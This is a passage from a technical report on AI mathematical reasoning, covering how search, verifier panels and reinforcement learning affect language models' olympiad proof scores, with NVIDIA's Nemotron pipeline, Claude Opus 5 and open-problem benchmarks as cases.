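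The figures need some caution because, on the IMO, the best of 32 attempts scored below a single attempt, which should almost never happen. The paper doesn't explain this, but the single-attempt run may have been lucky, or the scoring may have differed. The appendix also describes USAMO Problem 6 as solved through revision, while the table lists it as solved from the start.

A larger uncertainty is whether the verifier saw a reference solution. The prompt printed in the paper has a space for one, but the description of the search mentions only the problem and the candidate proof. If M3 had a human solution while checking, the search was much easier than a contest. MiniMax removed both contests from its proof-training data, but M3 came out almost a year after the 2025 IMO, so its general training text may have included discussions of the problems.

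### More attempts, better choice or repair

The table lists the gains as percentages of the available marks. For Huang and Yang's IMO results, five solved problems count as 35 points out of 42.

| Model and contest | Starting score | Score with the larger search | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, IMO 2025 | 38% (best of 32) | 83% (Huang and Yang) | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMO 2025 | 32% (best of 32) | 83% (Huang and Yang) | 52 |
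| Grok 4, IMO 2025 | 12% or 21% (best of 32) | 83% (Huang and Yang) | 62 to 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMC 2025 | 58% (model alone) | 95% (Huang and Yang) | 37 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, IMO 2025 | Not reported | 83% | Unknown |
| M3, IMO 2025 | 64% (one attempt) | 83% (MaxProof) | 19 |
| M3, USAMO 2026 | 62% (one attempt) | 86% (MaxProof) | 24 |

Such a gain can come from making more attempts, choosing better among them, or repairing a nearly correct proof. The clearest example of a gain from more attempts is M3 on the USAMO, where the first 32 attempts were enough to reach the final score.

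Selecting the best attempts depends on the judge, and models differ widely as judges. On the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team compared three models' marks with human-reviewed marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 86% and Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, while the human-reviewed marks were 74% and 47%. GPT-5.4's marks were almost identical to the reviewed ones. A scaffold that works well with GPT-5.4 as the judge could therefore pass over many good attempts with Gemini as the judge.

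In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested judging solutions by comparing them directly and by marking each one separately, and found that combining the two methods worked best. They also found that reinforcement learning improved models' scores as proof judges but didn't make them better at picking out solutions with correct final answers. They suggest that current models often reward a proof's style rather than its validity.

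Repairing a draft can produce a proof that the model would rarely or never write in a single attempt. Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, a laborious geometry problem, may be an example. In MathArena's test, the six models made 768 attempts at it in total, and the 24 proofs they submitted earned almost no marks. Yet Huang and Yang's pipeline solved it with three of those models. The knockouts might have eliminated correct proofs, but it is at least as plausible that a single attempt was too short for the calculation, given Gemini's limit on reasoning tokens.

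None of this helped with Problem 6. M3's best score was 0 after the first 32 attempts and still 0 after ten rounds of revision. The Gemini version of Huang and Yang's pipeline found the obvious arrangement of 4,048 tiles and then tried to prove that no arrangement could use fewer. The attempted proof assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. Far fewer tiles are enough, so a better-written version of the same argument would have been no closer to a solution.

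### Why the gains don't transfer to Google's and OpenAI's systems

The gains in this table range from 19 points to about 70, depending on the model, the contest and the starting score, so there is no typical gain to subtract from the 35 points that Google and OpenAI each scored in 2025. The companies also haven't disclosed the details needed to choose among these cases.

The final scores don't distinguish the systems either, since DeepSeekMath-V2, MaxProof, both companies' systems and all three versions of Huang and Yang's pipeline solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO and missed the sixth.

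Huang and Yang showed that a gold-level score didn't require a new model, because a public one could produce the proofs with enough checking and correction. Google and OpenAI may have used similar methods, but this result isn't evidence that they did. Both companies also worked within the contest's time limit, which the public experiments didn't try to match.

Even access to the companies' models might not be enough to isolate the effect of selection. Turning off the outside scaffold would stop the system from choosing among separate attempts, but it would not remove any searching that OpenAI's model did during its hours of thinking within a single attempt. A fair comparison would therefore also have to record the computing used within each attempt.

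## A gold-level system with its attempts and computing fully recorded

The official graders gave NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 IMO 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff. Moshkov and colleagues, who built it, report how many proofs it could write, how it chose among them and how much computing each problem took. They don't report what share of the models' attempts at each contest problem were correct.

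### Three versions of one model

The system works entirely in prose, without Lean, other tools or internet access. It uses three checkpoints, or saved versions, of NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter language model Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA has released all three. On the download page for one of them, *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, it recommends at least eight high-end GPUs (the chips that run most AI models).

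The GA checkpoint is the model's general release. SFT is GA after further training on proofs, revisions and critiques that another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote for about 15,800 hard problems. More than half of the 414,890 examples in this further training are judgments of proofs. The material therefore came from a model rather than directly from people, although people had written the problems and much of the text DeepSeek's model was trained on.

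RL is GA after reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. The team kept only problems that Nemotron had solved on one, two or three of four trial attempts. If a model always solves a problem, or never does, every attempt earns about the same reward, so training has no better attempts to reinforce.

### From 384 drafts to one submission

The search adapts the design of DeepSeekMath-V2. In the first round, each checkpoint writes 128 proofs of a problem, 384 in total. To make the proofs differ by more than chance, the program divides them among eight prompts. One prompt instructs the model to start with small lemmas, another to compare at least three approaches, and a third to look for counterexamples to its own answer.

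RL and SFT then each grade every proof eight times, using the same marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 as DeepSeek's verifier. The program accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are 1.

If the panel accepts none of the proofs, the program takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones and attaches up to eight critiques to each. Every checkpoint then writes four revisions of each proof, producing up to 192 new proofs. The search can run for eight rounds, including the first, so one problem can use up to 1,728 proofs and about 27,600 judgments.

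A checkpoint stops writing once the panel accepts one of its proofs, and the search ends with that round, leaving up to three finalists. Each of the three checkpoints marks every finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the program submits the finalist with the highest average over its 48 marks. If the panel never accepts a proof, the program submits the highest-ranked one.

The number of attempts still understates how much the models searched. Token totals from the team's later tests imply an average of about 200,000 tokens per attempt for RL and over 400,000 for SFT, which is easily enough for a model to try ideas and abandon them within a single attempt.

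### The contest run

The table gives the official marks and the resources that Moshkov and colleagues recorded. "Tokens to proof" counts all the tokens the system had generated on that problem by the time the submitted proof was available, including those in other drafts and judgments.

| Problem | Points | Round of submitted proof | Tokens to proof (millions) | Total tokens (millions) | Total GPU-hours |
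|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 | 218 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 | 318 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 | 641 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 | 231 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 | 253 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 | 650 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | | 707 | 2,310 | 4,785 |

The system used about 40 times as many tokens to reach its submitted proof for Problem 2 as for Problem 1. None of the 384 first drafts for Problem 2 passed the panel's review, and the proof that earned full marks was a revision. The other three complete solutions came from the first round, so the system may have needed many drafts for those problems but didn't need to revise them.

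The system produced all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of their sessions, but it worked on three problems at once and used a lot of hardware. Averaged over each session of four and a half hours, the computing was equivalent to about 560 GPUs running continuously for Problems 1 to 3 and about 500 for Problems 4 to 6.

The four complete solutions were worth 28 points, so the gold medal depended on partial credit for a problem the system had failed to solve. Some students were in the same position. The British Mathematical Olympiad lists one who won gold with 29 points, from full marks on the same four problems, one point on Problem 6 and none on Problem 3. The team reports only one run of the system, and with such a small margin, another run might well have missed gold.

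Problems 3 and 6 were not beyond AI in general, since the two systems with full marks, whose scores NDTV also reported, solved both.

### More searching on Problems 3 and 6

The proof submitted for Problem 3 was a first-round draft. The system generated another 535 million tokens before the deadline but found no proof that its verifier ranked higher. The team then let the search continue past the deadline, and the solution to Problem 3 still didn't improve.

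In the eighth round, after 8 hours and 25 minutes, the system produced a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave the still incomplete proof 4 points out of 7, but they didn't have the official marking scheme, so the mark is unofficial. With this mark, the total would have been 33. The improvement took 610 million more tokens, nearly doubling the number the system had used on the problem.

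The models' scores for both problems were too high. At the deadline, the search verifier's scores implied a total of about 32 points. After the contest, the team had a jury of models from three other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) mark the leading proofs, and its total was also about 32. The official total was 30, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot the models share.

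That may be right, but the models only gave too much credit to incomplete proofs, which is less serious than accepting them as complete. The 16-judgment panel never accepted a proof of either problem before the deadline, so both searches ran until then.

Some of the disagreement could also be about what partial progress is worth. To estimate the total, the team multiplied the verifier's average score by 7, so a proof with an average of 0.5 counted as 3.5 points. IMO marking doesn't work like that, because a proof can look half finished and still lack the idea that earns most of the points. The jury marked on the 0 to 7 scale, but without the official scheme. However, it took the lowest of the three marks, which should have made it strict.

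Giving too much credit to an incomplete proof can still damage a search. The program revises the highest-ranked proofs, so a convincing proof that can't be completed can displace a rougher but more promising draft. This could explain why the program got stuck on Problem 3, but it is equally possible that the models never produced a useful idea, in which case better selection would not help.

The verifier's scores tracked the jury's closely throughout the run, which the team takes as a sign that the verifier is reliable. This evidence is fairly weak, because there were only six official marks to compare with, and the verifier and the jury both scored the system's solutions too high on the two problems where it did not earn full marks.

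### How strict the judges have to be

To measure the verifier's errors on more proofs, the team used a development set of 30 problems. Twenty were new, from a collection written with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, and ten came from recent competitions. The team ran the full system on them, then compared each checkpoint's judgments of 300 of the resulting proofs with the jury's marks. A proof counted as correct if the jury gave it 7.

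The published percentages imply that 123 of the 300 proofs were correct and 177 were not. The table converts them into counts.

| Judges and rule | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Incorrect proofs accepted (of 177) |
|---|---|---|
| GA, all 8 judgments | 95 | 56 |
| RL, all 8 | 44 | 22 |
| SFT, all 8 | 38 | 8 |
| RL and SFT, all 16 (contest rule) | 23 | 2 |
| RL and SFT, at least 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
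| RL and SFT, at least 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |
| All three checkpoints, all 24 | 21 | 2 |

The contest rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs. Allowing two dissenting judgments raised that to 17%. The looser rule accepted 27 more correct proofs but also 28 more incorrect ones.

Requiring unanimity rejected 81% of the correct proofs. For this search, rejecting a correct proof is still a better error than accepting a wrong one. A false accept can end work on a problem with a wrong proof, whereas a rejected proof usually keeps a high rank, and the system can revise it or submit it by default.

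Given these rejections, the system may have solved Problem 2 in the first round without the panel accepting any of its correct proofs. In the audit, the panel accepted 19% of correct proofs on this problem. If 2% of the 384 first drafts were correct, there would be about eight correct drafts, and if the panel accepted correct proofs at the same rate as in the audit, there would be roughly a one in five chance that it accepted none of them.

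Combining RL and SFT worked because they caught different mistakes. Used on its own, SFT accepted eight incorrect proofs, and RL rejected six of these. Adding GA's judgments to the panel removed two correct proofs and no incorrect ones.

Of the two incorrect proofs that got through, one had only a minor formal flaw and received 6 points from the outside jury. The jury noticed that the other relied on a symmetry that doesn't exist and gave it 0. An explicit counterexample refutes that proof's answer, yet the three checkpoints gave it full marks in all 24 of their judgments. If the judgments had been independent, each with an even chance of missing the mistake, all 24 would have missed it about once in 17 million cases. They clearly weren't independent, which is unsurprising because the checkpoints are versions of one model, so repeating the judgments more often would probably not have helped.

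The 1.1% figure is based on only two false accepts, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.7%. It is not a general error rate for the system, because the team deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs in the audit, which made wrong proofs harder to spot than in an ordinary pool. The verdicts treated as correct also came from a jury of models, so a flaw that both the jury and the verifier missed counts as a success.

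### More attempts or a different model

The team also tested whether to use the first round's computing for more attempts from one checkpoint or for attempts from another. In each case, RL judged the proofs, and the jury marked the top-ranked proof for each of the 30 problems, for a maximum of 210 points.

| First-round attempts per problem | Tokens for writing proofs (billions) | Jury score out of 210 |
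|---|---|---|
| 128 from RL | 0.76 | 135 |
| 256 from RL | 1.59 | 139 |
| 64 from SFT | 0.80 | 121 |
| 128 from RL, 64 from SFT | 1.55 | 159 |
| 128 from RL, 128 from SFT | 2.36 | 159 |
| 128 from RL, 128 from GA | 1.06 | 140 |
| 128 from each of the three | 2.67 | 158 |

Doubling the number of attempts from RL added 4 points. Adding 64 attempts from SFT instead used about the same number of tokens and raised the score by 24 points, even though SFT scored lower than RL on its own.

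We would expect this if most problems were either fairly easy for RL or almost impossible for it. A second set of 128 attempts matters mainly when the pass rate is around 1%. It raises coverage from 47% to 72% at a pass rate of 0.5%, but coverage stays below 0.3% at a pass rate of one in 100,000. A differently trained model can have a much higher pass rate on the same problem.

The accepted proofs support this explanation. With 128 attempts from each of the RL and SFT checkpoints, the judge accepted proofs of 18 problems. Six had accepted proofs from both checkpoints, seven from RL only, and five from SFT only. Doubling RL's attempts produced an accepted proof for only one of those five.

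However, GA's attempts added no problem to the accepted total, so a different checkpoint doesn't always bring new solutions. One possible reason is that RL, which was trained from GA, solves much the same problems more often, while SFT had learned from DeepSeek's proofs. The team didn't test this.

A gap of 20 points on 30 problems is roughly three complete solutions, and the team reports one comparison rather than an average over repeated runs. The 4-point gain from doubling RL is less than one solution, so it could easily be noise. The evidence that mixing checkpoints helps is stronger than the evidence for any exact number of points gained.

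### How much revision added

The gains are largest when the score counts only proofs that the system's own verifier accepted. The table shows those scores after the first and last rounds, then the final score with unaccepted proofs included. For the single checkpoints, the same model wrote, judged and revised the proofs.

| System | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | Final score on all 30 problems |
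|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| RL | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| SFT | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| All three | 91 | 167 | 188 |

The first column makes the early drafts look worse than they were, because a correct proof that the verifier rejected scores zero. The comparison of first-round attempts is a fairer starting point. There, the RL judge ranked the drafts from all three checkpoints, and the best draft for each problem earned a total of 158 points. The full system finished at 188, so revision and the later choice of finalists added about 30 points, not the 97 the table seems to show. The 30-point gain is approximate because different judges ranked the proofs for the two totals.

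The comparison between checkpoints is also slightly unfair to GA. The team chose the 30 problems after a preliminary run of GA and included ten because GA had failed to solve them. The team also used this set to study its design choices, so the final system may do somewhat worse on problems that played no part in those choices.

Revision could turn an unpromising draft into a correct proof. In an earlier experiment, the team tried to save computing by judging each first draft only three times and keeping the best 32. In 44% of the problems that the standard search had solved through revision, this filter discarded the draft that had led to the accepted proof. Human experts graded 14 of the accepted proofs that the filter would have prevented and found 13 fully correct. The statement of the remaining problem was missing assumptions.

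That result matters for any system that relies on a quick first selection, because a judge that checks only whether a draft is correct will discard one that is wrong but contains most of a solution. The experts' marks are also among the few human checks on the proofs that the system accepted outside the contest.

Sharing ideas between drafts did not increase the final number of problems with accepted proofs. On 47 problems without an accepted first-round proof, the team tried revising either one draft at a time or four dissimilar drafts together. Each method led to accepted proofs for 22 problems, 21 of them the same. In another experiment, on 51 problems, the models extracted lessons from every draft and used them in later revisions. Progress was faster at first, but after ten rounds this method had produced accepted proofs for 42 problems, compared with 44 for ordinary revision.

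Google's Deep Think also combines lines of reasoning, but these experiments do not test its method. Nemotron combined drafts only after finishing them, whereas Deep Think may exchange partial results while still working on a problem.

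## Single attempts by newer models, and selection moved into training

NVIDIA's system wrote hundreds of proofs for each problem at the 2026 IMO and solved four of the six. That same month, Anthropic tested its new model Claude Opus 5 on the contest with four attempts at each problem, and a panel of judges accepted all 24 proofs. With no selection among the attempts, the score comes close to measuring the model's pass rate directly, which the companies' 2025 results could not.

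### From 25% to 95% on the US olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the 2025 problems. Each model made four attempts at each problem. For each problem, two experts with experience at or near the level of a national IMO team marked every attempt, so the scores are averages of single attempts.

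Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which the team added later, averaged 12.6. Sources disagree about whether Gemini came out before the problems were public. Petrov and colleagues write that it did, but *Beyond Benchmarks* implies that it did not, since it puts the best score by a model released before then at just under 5%.

Ten of Gemini's 10.3 points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. It scored zero on all four attempts at each of Problems 2, 5 and 6. More attempts might not have helped much, because the models tended to repeat the same wrong strategy. They also almost always presented their answers as correct. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution.

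Some of these models would have been very poor at selecting proofs. When o3-mini marked the proofs, it gave those written by a model called QwQ an average of 23.8 points, while the human graders gave them an average of 1.2.

A year later, several of the same researchers tested models on the 2026 USAMO through their MathArena project, again averaging scores over four attempts per problem. The prompt was one line asking for a rigorous proof. The team repeated requests that failed for technical reasons but did not discard wrong proofs.

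| Contest | Model | Average score of single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% |
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 30% |
| USAMO 2026 | Step 3.5 Flash | 45% |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% |
| USAMO 2026 | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 61% |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Four attempts at six problems are worth 168 points, and the exact percentages imply that GPT-5.4 earned 160 and GPT-5.5 earned 165. GPT-5.5 therefore lost three points over 24 proofs, so at least 21 were perfect.

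The grading was weakest on the two geometry problems, where solutions ran to pages of algebra. People reviewed every solution by hand, but for this algebra they assumed that a jury of three models had already found all the errors, so a mistake that all three missed would have gone through. Even if all of GPT-5.4's geometry proofs had deserved no points, it would still have scored at least 62%.

The two contests may also have differed in difficulty, so some of the rise from 25% to 95% could come from easier problems, but I doubt that this explains much of it. Results from two models on the same 2026 problems are better evidence. MiniMax's M3, which could write up to 112 proofs of each problem before submitting one, scored 36 points, while GPT-5.4 averaged 40 with a single attempt. Different graders marked the two models, but the stronger model's single attempt seems to have done at least as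 well as the weaker model's whole search.

Scaffolds also seem to add less as models improve. *AutoFyn Technical Report* compares each model's 2026 IMO score in its developer's own coding agent with its score in a more elaborate scaffold shared by all the models. The shared scaffold raised GLM 5.2 from 20.7 points to 32.0, but it added only 2.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and nothing for Claude Fable 5, which already had full marks. The smaller gains are partly a ceiling effect. The coding-agent runs also aren't quite unaided attempts, since the agents can use tools and return to their drafts.

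### Claude Opus 5 at the 2026 IMO

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which Opus 5 had no tools or scaffold. The model was asked to write a rigorous, self-contained proof and could produce up to 256,000 tokens per attempt at its highest reasoning effort.

For each problem, a model wrote a marking scheme, which Anthropic's staff checked against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then judged each proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. Human experts also marked the first proof of each problem in the packet and gave all six full marks. Because this choice was fixed in advance, nobody could show the experts only the best of the four proofs.

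The panel on its own would be less convincing. Judges Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had both marked too generously on the USAMO, and two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models. Requiring all three to agree helps, as long as they don't miss the same errors. Having people mark all 24 proofs would have been better.

If the panel was right every time, the model's average pass rate across the six problems is probably above 88%, since a model with that average would get 24 out of 24 at most about 5% of the time. The evidence on any single problem is much weaker, because a model with a 50% pass rate would still succeed four times out of four about 6% of the time. The six human marks alone are compatible with an average pass rate of around 61%.

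Anthropic allowed a second attempt only when the first used up its tokens without finishing. It ran the second at a lower effort, and one of the 24 solutions came from such a rerun. Rerunning unfinished attempts doesn't select for correctness, but a contestant who ran out of time wouldn't get another try. Counting the rerun solution as a failure would lower the average score from 42 to about 40.

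Anthropic doesn't describe any contamination check for this test. The dates largely rule out contamination, because the model's knowledge ends in May 2026 and the contest took place on 15 and 16 July. Solutions were online by the time of the test, but the model had no tools to look them up.

With enough attempts and a good verifier, a model that succeeds one time in a hundred could still get full marks in a contest, but it would essentially never produce 24 correct proofs in a row.

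### Search inside a single attempt

The 256,000-token limit is nearly eight times Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning limit in Huang and Yang's pipeline. A finished olympiad proof usually takes a few thousand tokens, so most of the 256,000 are available for trying and rejecting ideas.

If the model always recognises an idea that works, and the ideas are independent, trying 20 ideas in one attempt is as good as making 20 separate attempts with a perfect selector. Within a single attempt, later ideas can also build on earlier failures. But the model has to choose among the ideas itself, with no outside verifier to catch a bad choice.

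Even small models do some of this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, print an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had been through only the prediction stage of training. The question is about a town of 900 residents. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and everyone owns a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 residents own two of these things and 234 own three. If X residents own all four, then

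195 + 367 + 562 + 900 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X = 900,

which gives X = 73.

The model wrote down this equation at once, but made an addition error and got X = −88/3. It rejected that answer because the number of residents can't be negative, and started again. The second attempt ended with 900 = 1,924, which it also rejected as false. On the third attempt it went back to the first equation and got 73.

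The model really did check its own work, but its solution isn't correct. In the last calculation it wrote the sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and wrote 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancelled out. Yue and colleagues present the answer as an example of correct reasoning, so such errors are evidently easy to miss.

Stronger models can switch between answers for much longer. Anthropic describes a training transcript in which Opus 5 changed its answer to a probability question 30 times before settling on one. The question had two defensible answers, so the extra reasoning was mostly wasted.

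Better olympiad scores don't guarantee good self-checking, either. In a MathArena test called BrokenArXiv, models are asked to prove a plausible statement that has been altered to contradict a recent research result. They get full credit for answering that it is false or that they can't prove it. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the USAMO but only 38% on BrokenArXiv, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 72%. Olympiad problems that begin "prove that" don't test for this weakness, because the statement is always true.

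### How training turns selection into a higher pass rate

Reinforcement learning on checked answers, the method behind AlphaProof, starts like best-of-n. The training program then uses the correct attempts to change the model's parameters, instead of submitting one of them.

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The program then computes

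A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and attempts with a negative A less probable. With eight attempts and one success, the mean reward is 0.125, so A is about +2.65 for the correct attempt and about −0.38 for each of the others. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

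Suppose a model has a pass rate of 1% on a type of problem, which is odds of 1:99. If each round of training doubles the odds of success, after ten rounds they are 1,024:99, a pass rate of 91%. The model is now as likely to succeed in one attempt as it was in about 240 attempts with a perfect selector before training. The doubling is only an assumption, and progress would be slow at first, because at a 1% pass rate about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct one.

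This also suggests that training should help most on problems a model solves only some of the time, because reinforcement learning needs those successes. Epoch AI, looking at models from the time of GPT-5, attributed the remaining gap on harder competition problems to this kind of unreliability.

What the model learns has to carry over to new problems, or training would only be memorising solutions. Yue and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others. The table gives the average percentage of problems the model answered correctly in one attempt and the percentage it answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts.

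| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps helped almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. The next 300 added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which looks like overfitting. Meanwhile, the scores for 256 attempts fell.

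### Whether training extends a model's reach

Yue and colleagues compared several base models, which had been through only the prediction stage, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

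Training can raise a model's average score on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model has pass rates of 5% and 1% on two problems. Training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to 0.01%, because the model learns to favor an approach that works on the first problem over the one the second requires. The average pass rate for one attempt rises from 3% to about 30%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to about 51%.

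On the 2024 AIME, the base model reached the right answer at least once on 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model did so on 19, all of which were among the 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems.

Their explanation is that language gives a model too many options to explore. A program learning Go can find good moves by chance, but a language model that strays far from the text its earlier training made likely will mostly write nonsense and earn no reward. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, known as distillation, doesn't have this limitation. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

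NVIDIA's 2026 experiments suggest the same conclusion. The distilled version of its model solved problems that the version trained with reinforcement learning had not, while the general release solved no additional ones. However, NVIDIA didn't set out to test this question, and its general release was not a base model.

The claim that base models overtake trained ones is broader than the paper's own data support. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms on the same base model. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six trained versions had slightly higher coverage at 256 attempts than the base model. On the 821 new competition problems, three of the six did. These differences are tiny, so it is likely that a moderate amount of training left coverage about the same and that much more training on the same 2,000 problems reduced it.

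### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another objection is that the checker looked only at final answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model's attempts are more varied, which could give it more lucky hits. A plausible argument can also reach the right answer by luck, as the cancelling errors in the problem about the 900 residents show.

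Yue and colleagues anticipated this. They removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes get right without reasoning, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest ones the models had answered. The base model had answered seven of these and had at least one valid solution to five, with one other case unclear. The trained model had answered six and had valid solutions to four.

The base model's attempts do include valid reasoning, but its lead on these problems comes from just one of them. The people who checked the reasoning were probably also a little generous, given the example they chose to print. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming tasks, and those results are harder to dismiss because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

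Olympiad proofs set a still higher standard because every step must be correct. One correct final answer among hundreds of attempts is weak evidence that a base model could write a complete proof.

### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a reply from researchers at NVIDIA, argues that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve if training runs long enough. The falling coverage in the experiment with 2,000 problems doesn't refute this, because repeating a small set of problems is different from training for longer on a large and varied one. Yue and colleagues found that coverage improved slightly when they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, though the base model's coverage was still higher in the end. They leave open whether a larger scale would change the result.

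The dispute continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, whose title is a direct answer to the earlier paper. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder. It might work for the same reason as AlphaProof's practice on variations of the contest problems. Training on easier, related problems can raise the pass rate on a hard problem until the model solves it occasionally and can learn from it directly.

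Long proofs may provide the best argument that training can let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't in practice. A base model that gets each of ten steps right a quarter of the time writes the whole proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model writes the whole proof about 35% of the time.

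Each step was already well within the base model's reach, so in one sense the trained model has learned nothing new. But on complete proofs, the trained model would regularly solve a problem that the base model never solves. Yue and colleagues limit their comparison to realistic numbers of attempts, and with proofs this long, the trained model could do better within that limit.

None of these experiments settles the question for the models that now get full marks. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, its training runs were short, and the problems mostly had short answers. Nobody outside the companies can run the base models behind GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 a thousand times on an olympiad problem to see what they produce.

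### When the selection happened

A developer whose model has a 1% pass rate can generate about a hundred attempts at every new problem and pick out a correct one, or it can do the selecting in training and rely on a single attempt afterwards. If the training takes a million attempts and saves 99 on each later problem, the second approach uses fewer attempts in total after about 10,000 problems.

Selecting among attempts during a contest requires a verifier that works on the new problem. Selecting during training requires a verifier only for the practice problems, which can have known answers, but the model must then apply what it learned to new problems. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, it did so only in part. After 450 steps, the model answered 28% of new problems correctly in one attempt. Before this training, it had found a right answer to 69% of them when given 256 attempts at each.

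Opus 5's training also included reinforcement learning, so its 24 proofs came after a great deal of sampling and grading. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that involved mathematical proofs. Whether the model's score reflects "sampling" or "ability" therefore depends partly on when the selection happened. By the time of the contest, whatever the model had gained from earlier selection was already in its parameters, much as a contestant's years of practice are part of their ability.

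## Open problems as a stronger test of exceeding human mathematics

Several systems now have full marks at the IMO, so the contest can't measure how much better they might be. It also can't show whether a model has gone beyond every mathematician it learned from, because every Olympiad problem comes with a solution. An open problem has no known solution, so a model that solves one can't have taken the complete solution from its training data.

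### How open is an open problem?

Some problems listed as open have already been solved. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, posed so many problems that people lost track of some of the published solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts one group of Erdős problems in a chapter on literature search and another in a chapter on new results. Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it doesn't show that a model has exceeded human mathematicians.

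Other solutions combine published techniques in new ways. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) follow Terence Tao in treating novelty as a matter of degree. They warn that even experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

A problem can also be open because hardly anyone has tried it. The coverage formula applies to people too. If each serious attempt by an expert has probability q of succeeding, and m experts try independently, the problem stays open with probability (1 − q)^m. If q is 30%, a problem that only one expert has tried has a 70% chance of still being open. After 100 serious attempts, that chance is only about 5%, even if q is 3%. Mathematicians share training and habits, so their attempts aren't fully independent, but decades of failure by many people are still far better evidence that a problem is hard than the fact that it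 is open.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, has criticised the site's use as an AI benchmark, partly because many of the problems that AI systems solved were obscure and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems that had been the subject of many papers, and calls their solution by AI a watershed.

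### Success rates on fixed lists of problems

Companies tend to announce the problems their models solve and leave out the ones they don't. Researchers can avoid this by fixing a list of problems in advance and reporting every result. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) does this with 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where mathematicians record number sequences and the patterns they suspect but can't prove. A model succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

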